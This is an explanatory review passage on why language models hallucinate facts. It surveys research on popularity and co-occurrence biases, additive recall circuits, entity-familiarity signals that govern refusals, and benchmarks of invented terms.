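Co-occurrence is useful for a model to learn because it is usually a good guide to the correct answer. When Kang and Choi limited the options to the answers that occur for each relation, picking the one that co-occurred most with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) that models are biased toward learning these statistics instead of the facts themselves, and that this explains why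 models struggle to learn new facts from a few texts.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the wrong answers. They asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models, all old by now, were a November 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The researchers measured popularity by sitelinks and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both entities.

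Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right answers, and about 20% to 40% co-occurred with the target more often than the right answers did. The other models' wrong answers were more popular at similar rates, but for films and songs they rarely co-occurred with the target more often than the right answers did.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
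|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median sitelinks of its wrong answers | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Median sitelinks of the right answers it missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Other five models: wrong answer more popular | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Other five models: wrong answer co-occurs more | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

ChatGPT's film errors go against the popularity claim. The directors it wrongly named had a median of 5 sitelinks, compared with 21 for the true directors, so its wrong answers were typically more obscure. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because in at least some of their analyses Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to any name they could not find, which would make an invented or misspelled director look extremely obscure. ChatGPT also got only 828 films wrong, and these may be unusual.

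The wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave for basketball players fit the claim best, but they look like default answers. ChatGPT named only about 1,150 different cities in its 8,667 wrong answers, compared with about 650 different directors in its 828 wrong answers about films. Some repetition is inevitable with so many answers, and many players do come from the same cities. But a model with almost no information about most of the players would also produce this pattern if it defaulted to big cities, without confusing any player with another specific person.

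### How often a guess would be more famous

A figure such as 60% means little unless we know how often a guesser's wrong answers would be more popular than the correct answer. Ni and colleagues don't give this baseline, but a small example shows roughly what it would be.

Suppose five directors have 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 sitelinks, and each made one film. A guesser who knows nothing picks one of the four wrong directors at random for each film. Across the five films, exactly half of the possible wrong answers are more famous than the correct one, because each pair of directors can be confused in either direction.

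Now suppose that the guesser knows who made the films by the two most famous directors and guesses only on the other three. For the director with 5 sitelinks, all four wrong answers are more famous. For the one with 10, three are, and for the one with 20, two are. So nine of the twelve possible wrong answers, or 75%, are more famous than the right one, although the guesser has no preference for famous names. Real models also fail more often when the right answer is obscure. In the song data, the right answer had a median of 64 sitelinks on the questions ChatGPT answered correctly and 31.5 on those it didn't.

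So the rates for films and songs, mostly between 45% and 65%, are about what guessing could produce. The 69% to 79% for basketball is more suggestive, but a guesser who always named the most famous city would score close to 100%, so the default route alone can produce a high rate.

Co-occurrence is more informative here, at least for films. A director picked at random will usually share no Wikipedia article with the film, so even a co-occurrence rate of 5% to 10% may be above chance. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes names a film's producer as its director, which would be a wrong-relation error. But co-occurrence can't explain most of the film errors, because in four of the five open models, at least half of the wrong directors shared no article with the film. If those answers came from a neighbor, it was probably one that the model represents similarly to the target, rather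 than one that appears alongside it in texts.

Popularity and co-occurrence also differ in how well they predict a model's confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They used partial correlations, which show how two quantities vary together after the influence of the others is removed. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with co-occurrence for films (0.50) and songs (0.66), but not with the answer's popularity (−0.11 and −0.01). The open models were less consistent, and in several of them popularity predicted confidence in wrong film answers slightly better than co-occurrence did. For basketball, where the typical player and birthplace appear together in only one article, co-occurrence barely predicted confidence.

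Ni and colleagues then reduced the models' overconfidence by training a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the model's confidence, the popularity of the target, the popularity of the answer and how often the two appeared together. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

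Most of that improvement came from lowering confidence across the board, which required no popularity data. A network given only the model's confidence learned to do this and cut the error to 0.052. Adding co-occurrence helped mainly with telling right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. It helped because right answers tend to co-occur with the target more than wrong answers do, even when the model is equally confident in both. If wrong answers usually had the stronger association, a high count would have suggested that an answer was wrong.

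### Choosing between two scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares fame with a base rate. The larger part of its benchmark, TrapQA, is called Scientist QA and asks a model to choose between two named scientists. The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and searched for pairs with very similar profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

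One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

The researchers tested four models without web search, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning; random guessing would give 50%. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.76% to 10.26%. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%, so the models could compare the candidates once they had the facts.

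To test whether the models had stored those facts, the researchers asked two separate yes-or-no questions for each pair, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, yet chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. In six of the eight configurations, more than half of the errors were on pairs for which the model had answered both questions correctly.

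The researchers also report that models got both questions wrong in at most 5.50% of their errors, and treat this as the share due to complete ignorance. That share is probably too low, because the correct answers are always one yes and one no. A model that lacks the relevant facts will get one right if it answers no to both, and will get both right a quarter of the time if it answers at random. Still, guessing can't plausibly account for all the errors after two correct answers, especially in models that answered both questions correctly for well over 80% of pairs.

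All eight configurations made errors less often when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the rest. The researchers measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of all questions, but in only 44.64% to 57.12% of the errors, depending on the configuration. Errors were also less common when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1% of scientists.

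The format of the questions probably explains part of this. Knowing a fact that rules out the wrong candidate often helps a model answer correctly, and models know more facts about famous people. Almost any model knows that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. In all eight configurations, when a model got just one of the two yes-or-no questions right, it was more likely to choose the wrong candidate if it had missed the question about that candidate than if it had missed the one about the right candidate.

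A forced choice also makes it easier for a model to give an obscure answer than open recall does. In open recall, a rare name is one of many the model could produce, and it may give a famous one simply because it produces that name more readily. A forced choice puts both names in the prompt, so the model only has to pick one. Scientist QA also gives the facts and asks for the person, while most questions about obscure entities do the reverse. Its result is good evidence against a general preference for famous names, but fame could still matter when a model has to come up with a birthplace or an employer.

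Fame can matter even in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps each question and its right answer fixed and swaps in wrong options of different popularity, measured by page views. Models picked well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct Marie de' Medici, who had fewer page views. This design isolates the effect of fame better than Scientist QA's, because the question stays the same when the wrong answer changes. But the swapped options can also differ in their associations. Both women were married to Henry IV of France, so the model may have chosen Marguerite because of that link as well as her fame.

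According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), models also often fail to use their own numerical knowledge when they compare two things by size. A model might, for example, give the correct populations of two cities and still name the smaller one as larger. The paper considers popularity as one of the shortcuts that models could use instead of the numbers, since famous cities tend to be larger.

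### Why a frequent association might win

TrapQA includes a mathematical model of how a frequent association could override the right answer, an idea it shares with the overshadowing account. In this model, a prompt contains keys (cues or candidates that stand out), and each key brings up tasks (relations or procedures that the language model has learned to connect with it).

Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The key "50 meters" suggests walking, while "car wash" suggests that the car needs to be there. Many models wrongly recommend walking. The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions of this kind, and the four models tested got between 3.6% and 36.4% of them wrong. In the other kind of error, the model attends to the right key but retrieves the wrong relation. For example, a question might ask which physicist did *not* formulate special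 relativity, with Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. Text links relativity with Einstein so often that the model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not".

The probability of an answer is a sum over all pairs of a key and a task:

*P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(key, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key, task)*

Before the prompt has any influence, the weight of each pair depends on how common it is in the training text. This is the frequency of the key multiplied by the frequency of the task given that key. The researchers then make three assumptions:

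1. Only two keys matter, the right one and the shortcut, and the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight.
2. The same is true of the two tasks.
3. Each path leads almost only to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the correct path is in the right one.

The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are therefore at least roughly the ratio of the two pairs' frequencies. If the shortcut pair appears 900 times in the training text and the correct pair 100 times, the wrong answer is at least about nine times as likely as the right one.

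The result follows mainly from the first two assumptions. If nothing else in the prompt can change the relative weights, the decisive fact has no effect, and the model follows the more common association. The result describes what happens when a language model ignores the decisive fact, but doesn't explain why it would. Taken literally, the assumptions also imply an error whenever the shortcut pair is the more frequent one, which is hard to reconcile with error rates as low as 2.50%.

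A more realistic version lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each path by up to a factor *B*. The shortcut is then certain to outweigh the correct path only if it is more than *B*² times as frequent, which means more than 100 times if *B* is 10. With a smaller advantage, the outcome depends on how much the prompt changes each weight.

The researchers add that the first assumption may fail if the training text often mentions the two candidates together, because the language model may then have learned to tell them apart. If so, co-occurrence between two similar scientists would prevent errors, whereas in Kang and Choi's examples, co-occurrence between a subject and a wrong answer seems to cause them. Both can be true, since a text that compares two people can also teach the difference between them, but nobody seems to have tested the prediction in Scientist QA.

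If the frequency of a candidate's name were all that mattered, famous wrong candidates should have caused more errors, but they caused fewer. The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award, an institution or a role. The ten questions that all eight configurations got wrong are consistent with this. Five were about education or an institution, three were about an award, and two were about an office or occupation. But most biographical facts fall into these categories, and a question that every model gets wrong may have a faulty answer key. The researchers had no access to the training text and did not measure any of the frequencies in their explanatory model, so their conclusion rests mainly on ruling out fame.

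### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measure associations in the model's own behavior. Their unit is the subsequence, a selection of tokens that keeps the original order but can skip tokens in between. They define the association between a subsequence in the prompt and a wrong answer in the output as follows:

*Ψ = log (P(wrong answer in output | subsequence in prompt) ÷ P(wrong answer in output))*

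This is pointwise mutual information (PMI) applied to prompts and outputs. If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of a model's outputs overall but in 8% of those for prompts containing a certain subsequence, the ratio would be 8, for a PMI of 3 bits.

Their main example comes from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. The prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model may continue with Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely because he composed songs for the film, even though this detail is no evidence that he is the singer described.

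If the subsequences act independently, an answer's log probability is the log of its base rate plus the sum of their associations with it. Independence is an approximation, since "Lion" and "Lion King" overlap, but the equation is useful because it separates fame from association. A famous name has a high base rate whatever the prompt contains, and the words of the prompt then raise or lower its probability. When Sun and colleagues compare a wrong answer with the right one, they assume for simplicity that both have about the same base rate, which removes fame from the comparison.

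To find the subsequence behind a particular error, they use a tracing method:

1. Make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that the model represents similarly, such as "Robert" for "Raymond".
2. Run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the wrong answer.
3. Score each single token by its association with the wrong answer and keep the best 20. Extend these by one token at a time, keeping the best 20 at every length.
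4. Put the winning subsequence into new prompts, with other words filled in by language models or at random, and count how often the wrong answer comes back.

With subsequences half as long as the original prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion weights repeated the wrong answer in 46.5% of the new prompts, compared with 19.8% for the best existing method. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The test included errors in biographies, scholarly references, computer code and arithmetic. For each type of error, the researchers chose the 100 prompts whose errors recurred most often, so a typical error may be harder to trace.

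In one of these tests, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a machine learning paper from its web link alone. It described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a very widely used training method. The tracing method picked out pieces of the link, including digits that encode the year, that made GPT-4o describe "Adam" even when surrounded by random words in several languages. Fame and association probably both contributed, because the digits pointed to papers from around 2014 and "Adam" is among the best known of them.

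Sun and colleagues also checked OLMo's errors against its training text, about 400 million documents. For each traced error, they calculated what share of the documents containing the triggering subsequence also contain the wrong answer. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation is some of the most direct evidence that such errors come from associations in the training text, but the measure doesn't separate association from fame. A very common name will appear in a large share of any set of documents, even if it has no special link to the trigger. Dividing by the name's frequency in the whole collection, as PMI does, would remove that effect. Doing the same calculation for the right answer would then show whether the wrong one had the stronger association.

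## How the recall circuit lets a wrong attribute through

Associations in the training text can make a wrong answer likely, but the attention heads and MLPs that carry out recall produce the answer. Geva and colleagues' three steps describe what these components do when recall succeeds. The same components also run when the model has stored little about the target, and they still score every possible answer, so some answer always scores highest. Because a chatbot can decline to answer, an explanation of borrowed facts has to cover both why the wrong answer scores highest and why the model answers at all.

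### Scores that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". After the last layer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the score of "Italy" is roughly a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. The researchers calculated each contribution separately and split each head's contribution by the tokens it copied from, to see how much came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country of".

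Some heads, called subject heads, copy mainly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whether or not they fit the relation in the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads copy mainly from the relation. When the prompt is about a country's capital, they raise the scores of many cities, mostly the same ones whatever the country is. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last token, like relation heads, raise the scores of many possible answers without favoring the right one.

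None of these contributions has to be enough on its own. Chughtai and colleagues compare the process to a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. The test adds one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5 and passes, while 9 scores −0.5 and fails. Similarly, "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. "Rome" gets its support mostly from the subject, and "Spain" mostly from the relation.

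Both kinds of losing candidate can rank just behind the winner. Pythia-2.8B, the open model the researchers studied most, ranked Albania second and Rome third for the country the Colosseum is in. For the university where Stephen Hawking was a professor, it ranked Cambridge first, then Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford.

The study used only 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, and kept only those where the right answer ranked in the top ten. The researchers found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but did not measure how much each kind matters. They also saw early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Using their account to explain errors is therefore an inference, although a natural one.

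### A default answer in numbers

Suppose that a prompt asks which sport someone plays, and that only three answers matter. Each answer gets a score, which the model then converts into a probability:

*score = relation's contribution + subject's contribution*

*P(answer) = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all answers)*

In this invented example, the relation adds 3.0 to football's score, 2.5 to basketball's and 0.5 to fencing's, whoever the person is. The second number in each sum below is the subject's contribution.

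| Target | Football | Basketball | Fencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fencer | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 (7%) | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 (4%) | 0.5 + 5.0 = 5.5 (88%) |
| Obscure fencer | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 (55%) | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 (33%) | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 (12%) |
| Obscure fencer who shares a basketball player's surname | 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 (35%) | 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5 (57%) | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 (8%) |

For the obscure fencer in the second row, the model gives the default answer, football. The information it stores about her all favors fencing, but her contribution would have to exceed 2.5 to overcome football's default advantage. If this happens often, we would expect models to store many facts they fail to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found.

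The third row shows a simple version of the neighbor route. The surname adds 1.0 to basketball, enough to put it ahead. If the famous fencer had the same surname, fencing would still have a probability of 82%. A slight resemblance to someone else therefore matters most when the model's knowledge of the target is weak.

Subject heads also suggest how the wrong-relation route might work. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, Pythia ranked "Paris" third, behind France and Belgium. Paris is strongly linked to the tower, but the relation probably gives it little support because it isn't a country. When the question is where Barack Obama was born, both the subject and the relation support Chicago, because it is a city linked to him. They also support Honolulu, and the additive account doesn't explain how a model distinguishes the city where someone was born from the city where he worked.

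The relation heads favored much the same answers for every subject, as a default would, but Chughtai and colleagues did not check whether those answers are the most common ones in the training text. Albania ranked second for the Colosseum, which suggests that frequency only partly explains the default.

### Two places where recall fails

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers directly in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts and took the most probable capitalized token as the answer, so the models could not decline to answer.

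They then checked whether the right answer had been available earlier in the computation. At the subject's last token, they used each MLP's output to rank the whole vocabulary. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning the MLPs had supplied too little knowledge of the subject. If it did reach the top 1%, they called the error an extraction failure, meaning the upper attention heads had failed to pick it out.

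| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The 1% threshold is generous. For Llama-2 it covers the top 320 tokens, and the right answer needs to rank among them in only one of 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent in each layer, it would pass more than a quarter of the time. So some of the extraction failures are probably cases where the model had no useful knowledge of the subject.

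A second test adapted Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore method, which does not require converting MLP outputs into rankings. The researchers selected the cases in which noise made the model prefer the right answer, then restored the original output of one component at a time and measured how much of the error returned. Most of the effect came from lower MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers just before the answer for extraction failures. Each type of error thus depends on the components that the first test implicated.

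Yu and colleagues also measured the association between each subject and answer by multiplying their input vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them before the first layer. In both types of error, the wrong answer had a stronger average association with the subject than the right one did:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment failures | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Extraction failures | 1.17 | 1.69 |

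This is a better fit than Kang and Choi's document counts for the idea that models take facts from strongly associated entities. But a product of two vectors also grows with their lengths, so this measure may partly reflect how common the answer is.

Noise corrected extraction failures more easily, perhaps because the model was already close to preferring the right answer. It still preferred the wrong answer in 45% of these cases, compared with 86% for enrichment failures. The researchers also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their reported average uncertainty is slightly lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), so certainty is not a good way to tell the two apart.

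An enrichment failure resembles the default route, and an extraction failure resembles the wrong-relation route. The match is loose because the classification depends only on the right answer's rank and doesn't identify the source of the wrong answer, which could be a neighbor in either case.

Later work supports the general distinction more than the exact locations. Calderon and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their tests, as do Cheang and colleagues, but neither group repeats the test on MLP outputs. The backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found also suggest that a fault in one lower MLP may not be enough to make enrichment fail.

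### How a model recognizes a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal inside the model that distinguishes names it knows facts about from names it doesn't. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant*

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of numbers, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is active. Training penalizes the autoencoder for every direction it uses, so most strengths are zero. The active directions often correspond to something a person can interpret, such as a positive or negative tone.

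The search for recognition directions had four steps:

1. Take about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and ask the model for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director.
2. Label an entity known if the model gets at least two facts right and unknown if it gets them all wrong. Drop the rest.
3. Record which directions are active at the last token of each name. Score each direction by the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse when looking for an "unknown" direction.
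4. For each direction, find its lowest score across the four entity types, and choose the direction for which this is highest.

The last step favors directions that work for every type of entity. The researchers found such directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known direction, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown one.

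In a test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown direction was active for 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the known direction for 6% to 22%. The signal is therefore real but unreliable, although a few of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway. The directions also appear to measure more than how predictable a name's tokens are, since their correlation with predictability was below 0.07 in all three models across a large sample of web text.

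**Effect on refusals.** The autoencoders came from models that had only been pretrained, but the directions also affected the chat versions. Adding the unknown direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known direction reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the known direction did not reduce refusals. Fine-tuning probably taught the chat models to use a signal that was already present after pretraining.

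The additions were large, about twice the length of the original hidden state, and changing a hidden state this much can disrupt far more than the model's recognition of a name. With no addition, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst, perhaps because his name looks German. Moderate additions of the unknown direction made it decline to answer. With larger ones, it described him as a soccer player and then replaced his name with "Leo Barnhart".

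The upper attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one of these heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Adding the unknown direction lowered attention to names, even known ones, and adding the known direction raised it.

To check this, Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random ones from the same autoencoder. The known direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random directions in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown direction outperformed nine.

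Together with the additive account, this suggests another reason why obscure targets get default answers. If the heads pay less attention to an unfamiliar name, the subject contributes less to the scores, and the relation has more influence on the answer. Any correct knowledge the model has about the target would also count for less. None of these studies measured the whole chain on a borrowed fact.

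### Why a chatbot answers at all

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They first gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologized and said it could find no record of an athlete with that name.

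To trace the difference, they replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute that has 30 million features, which are similar to the directions in a sparse autoencoder. They labeled features based on the texts that activate them, and mapped how the features affect one another on a given prompt. Then they tested the map by changing features in the original model.

According to their account, the model refuses by default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball".

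Several interventions fit this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model output a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

Contrary to this account, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among these.

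The Batkin answers also show that suppressing refusals explains little about borrowed facts. With the refusal removed, the model gave the right type of answer, a sport, but its choice of sport was apparently close to random. For the model to borrow a fact, something else must make it favor one particular answer.

### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues also analyzed an error that occurred without any intervention. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their colleagues, the model declined to name one.

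For Batson, the can't-answer features were active and the known-answer features were not. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were already active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the can't-answer features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer.

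This is good evidence about why the model answered at all. Recognizing Karpathy's name helped suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't retrieve one of his papers. Because recognizing a person can suppress the refusal even when the model doesn't know the particular fact, the mechanism may do least to prevent errors about people who are fairly well known. That would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors depending strongly on the subject are more common for popular subjects.

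The experiment doesn't explain why the model chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues call it a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in the field, but they did not trace where the title came from. All three routes are possible:

- The title could be a default for any question about a deep learning paper.
- Karpathy's representation could resemble that of one of the paper's real authors, such as Ilya Sutskever, who was also a founding member of OpenAI.
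- Karpathy really did co-write a different paper about the ImageNet image recognition contest, so the model could have retrieved a true link to ImageNet and attached the wrong paper to it.

Asking the same question about other deep learning researchers would help distinguish these explanations. If the model gave the same title for most of them whenever it failed to decline, a default would be the most likely explanation. If it did so only for researchers connected to ImageNet, the third explanation would be more plausible. A more direct test would be to measure how much Karpathy's name raises the title's score, as Chughtai and colleagues did for correct answers.

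### Recognition without refusal

Newer models also have recognition signals, but many don't use them to decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Polish Bielik and PLLuM families. The questions were in Polish and covered 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities of varying popularity, plus 240 invented ones.

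In the largest model of each family, a probe at the last token of the question separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, before the model answered. Classifiers that used only the names' spelling reached up to 0.79, so unusual spelling may explain part of the probe's performance, but probably not all.

Only Gemma 4 ever declined to answer. Qwen3-14B, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, including 400 about invented names. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers about just 7 of 240 real entities. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities.

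Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, using 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He took the average difference between the hidden states for well-known names and the others, and added or subtracted it at one middle layer:

| Athletes | Normal refusal rate | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, made less familiar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented, made more familiar | 73% | 0% |

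After the second change, the model fluently invented biographies for the unfamiliar athletes. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and often led to nonsense. These results support Ferrando and colleagues' account in a newer model, where greater familiarity had a much stronger effect than in theirs. However, Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, and he changed the hidden states throughout the answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not how much the model's normal refusals depend on it.

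A separate direction in a later layer was more closely related to refusal. Pushing against it cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing toward it did not make the model decline questions about well-known athletes. Familiarity and refusal are therefore at least partly separate inside Gemma, which suggests that another model could track whether an entity is familiar without refusing questions about unfamiliar ones.

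The familiarity signal also seems to depend on a model's training data. It rose with an entity's Wikipedia page views in the Polish model families (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), but hardly at all in Gemma 4 or Qwen3 (at most 0.11). Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma and Qwen could often distinguish invented names from real ones, but their signal barely differed between obscure and famous Polish writers.

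Refusal rates also differ widely between models on questions other than the Polish ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the questions in a standard test about entities of varying popularity, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognize people's names, divides its models into a group that often declines and a group that always produces a confident biography, even if it describes the wrong person.

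### What models do with names that don't exist

The questions in PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's collection of invented terms and names, show how much a refusal depends on the wording. Some ask whether a thing exists, while others assume that it does and ask what it means or when or where it originated. The table gives the percentage of questions about invented terms to which a model responded as though the term were real.

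| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |

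Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model tested, did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four question types, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter version did worse than its small one whenever the question assumed that the term was real. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, almost always rejected an invented term when asked whether it existed. But it still often gave a place of origin for invented terms, though less often when it reasoned more.

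Specialist training had mixed effects. Google's medical model MedGemma answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, down from 90% for the general model it builds on. But a medical version of Mistral answered 76%, up from 67% for the original, and a legal version answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms, up from 64%.

Jung and Gonen did not look inside the models, so their results don't show whether a recognition signal was absent or simply failed to prevent an answer. The low rates on questions about existence suggest that the models often had enough information to reject the term. A question about its meaning may favor an explanation strongly enough to override that information. In the additive account, this would be another case of the relation outweighing a weak subject. Web search often helps chatbots decline such questions, because a search for an invented term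 finds nothing. It may help less with an obscure real person, because a search can return a few pages about someone else.

Even when a model declines to answer, its response can still contain false facts. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 refusals by hand and found that 11 contained false information about something related. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the incident was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport, with a false date.

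## How a strong association suppresses a weaker true one

A model can store the right answer to a question and still give a wrong one. In the additive account, this happens whenever another answer gets a higher total score. The overshadowing hypothesis predicts that a common pattern in the training text will suppress a rarer one that shares most of its words, even if every sentence in that text is true.

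### What overshadowing means

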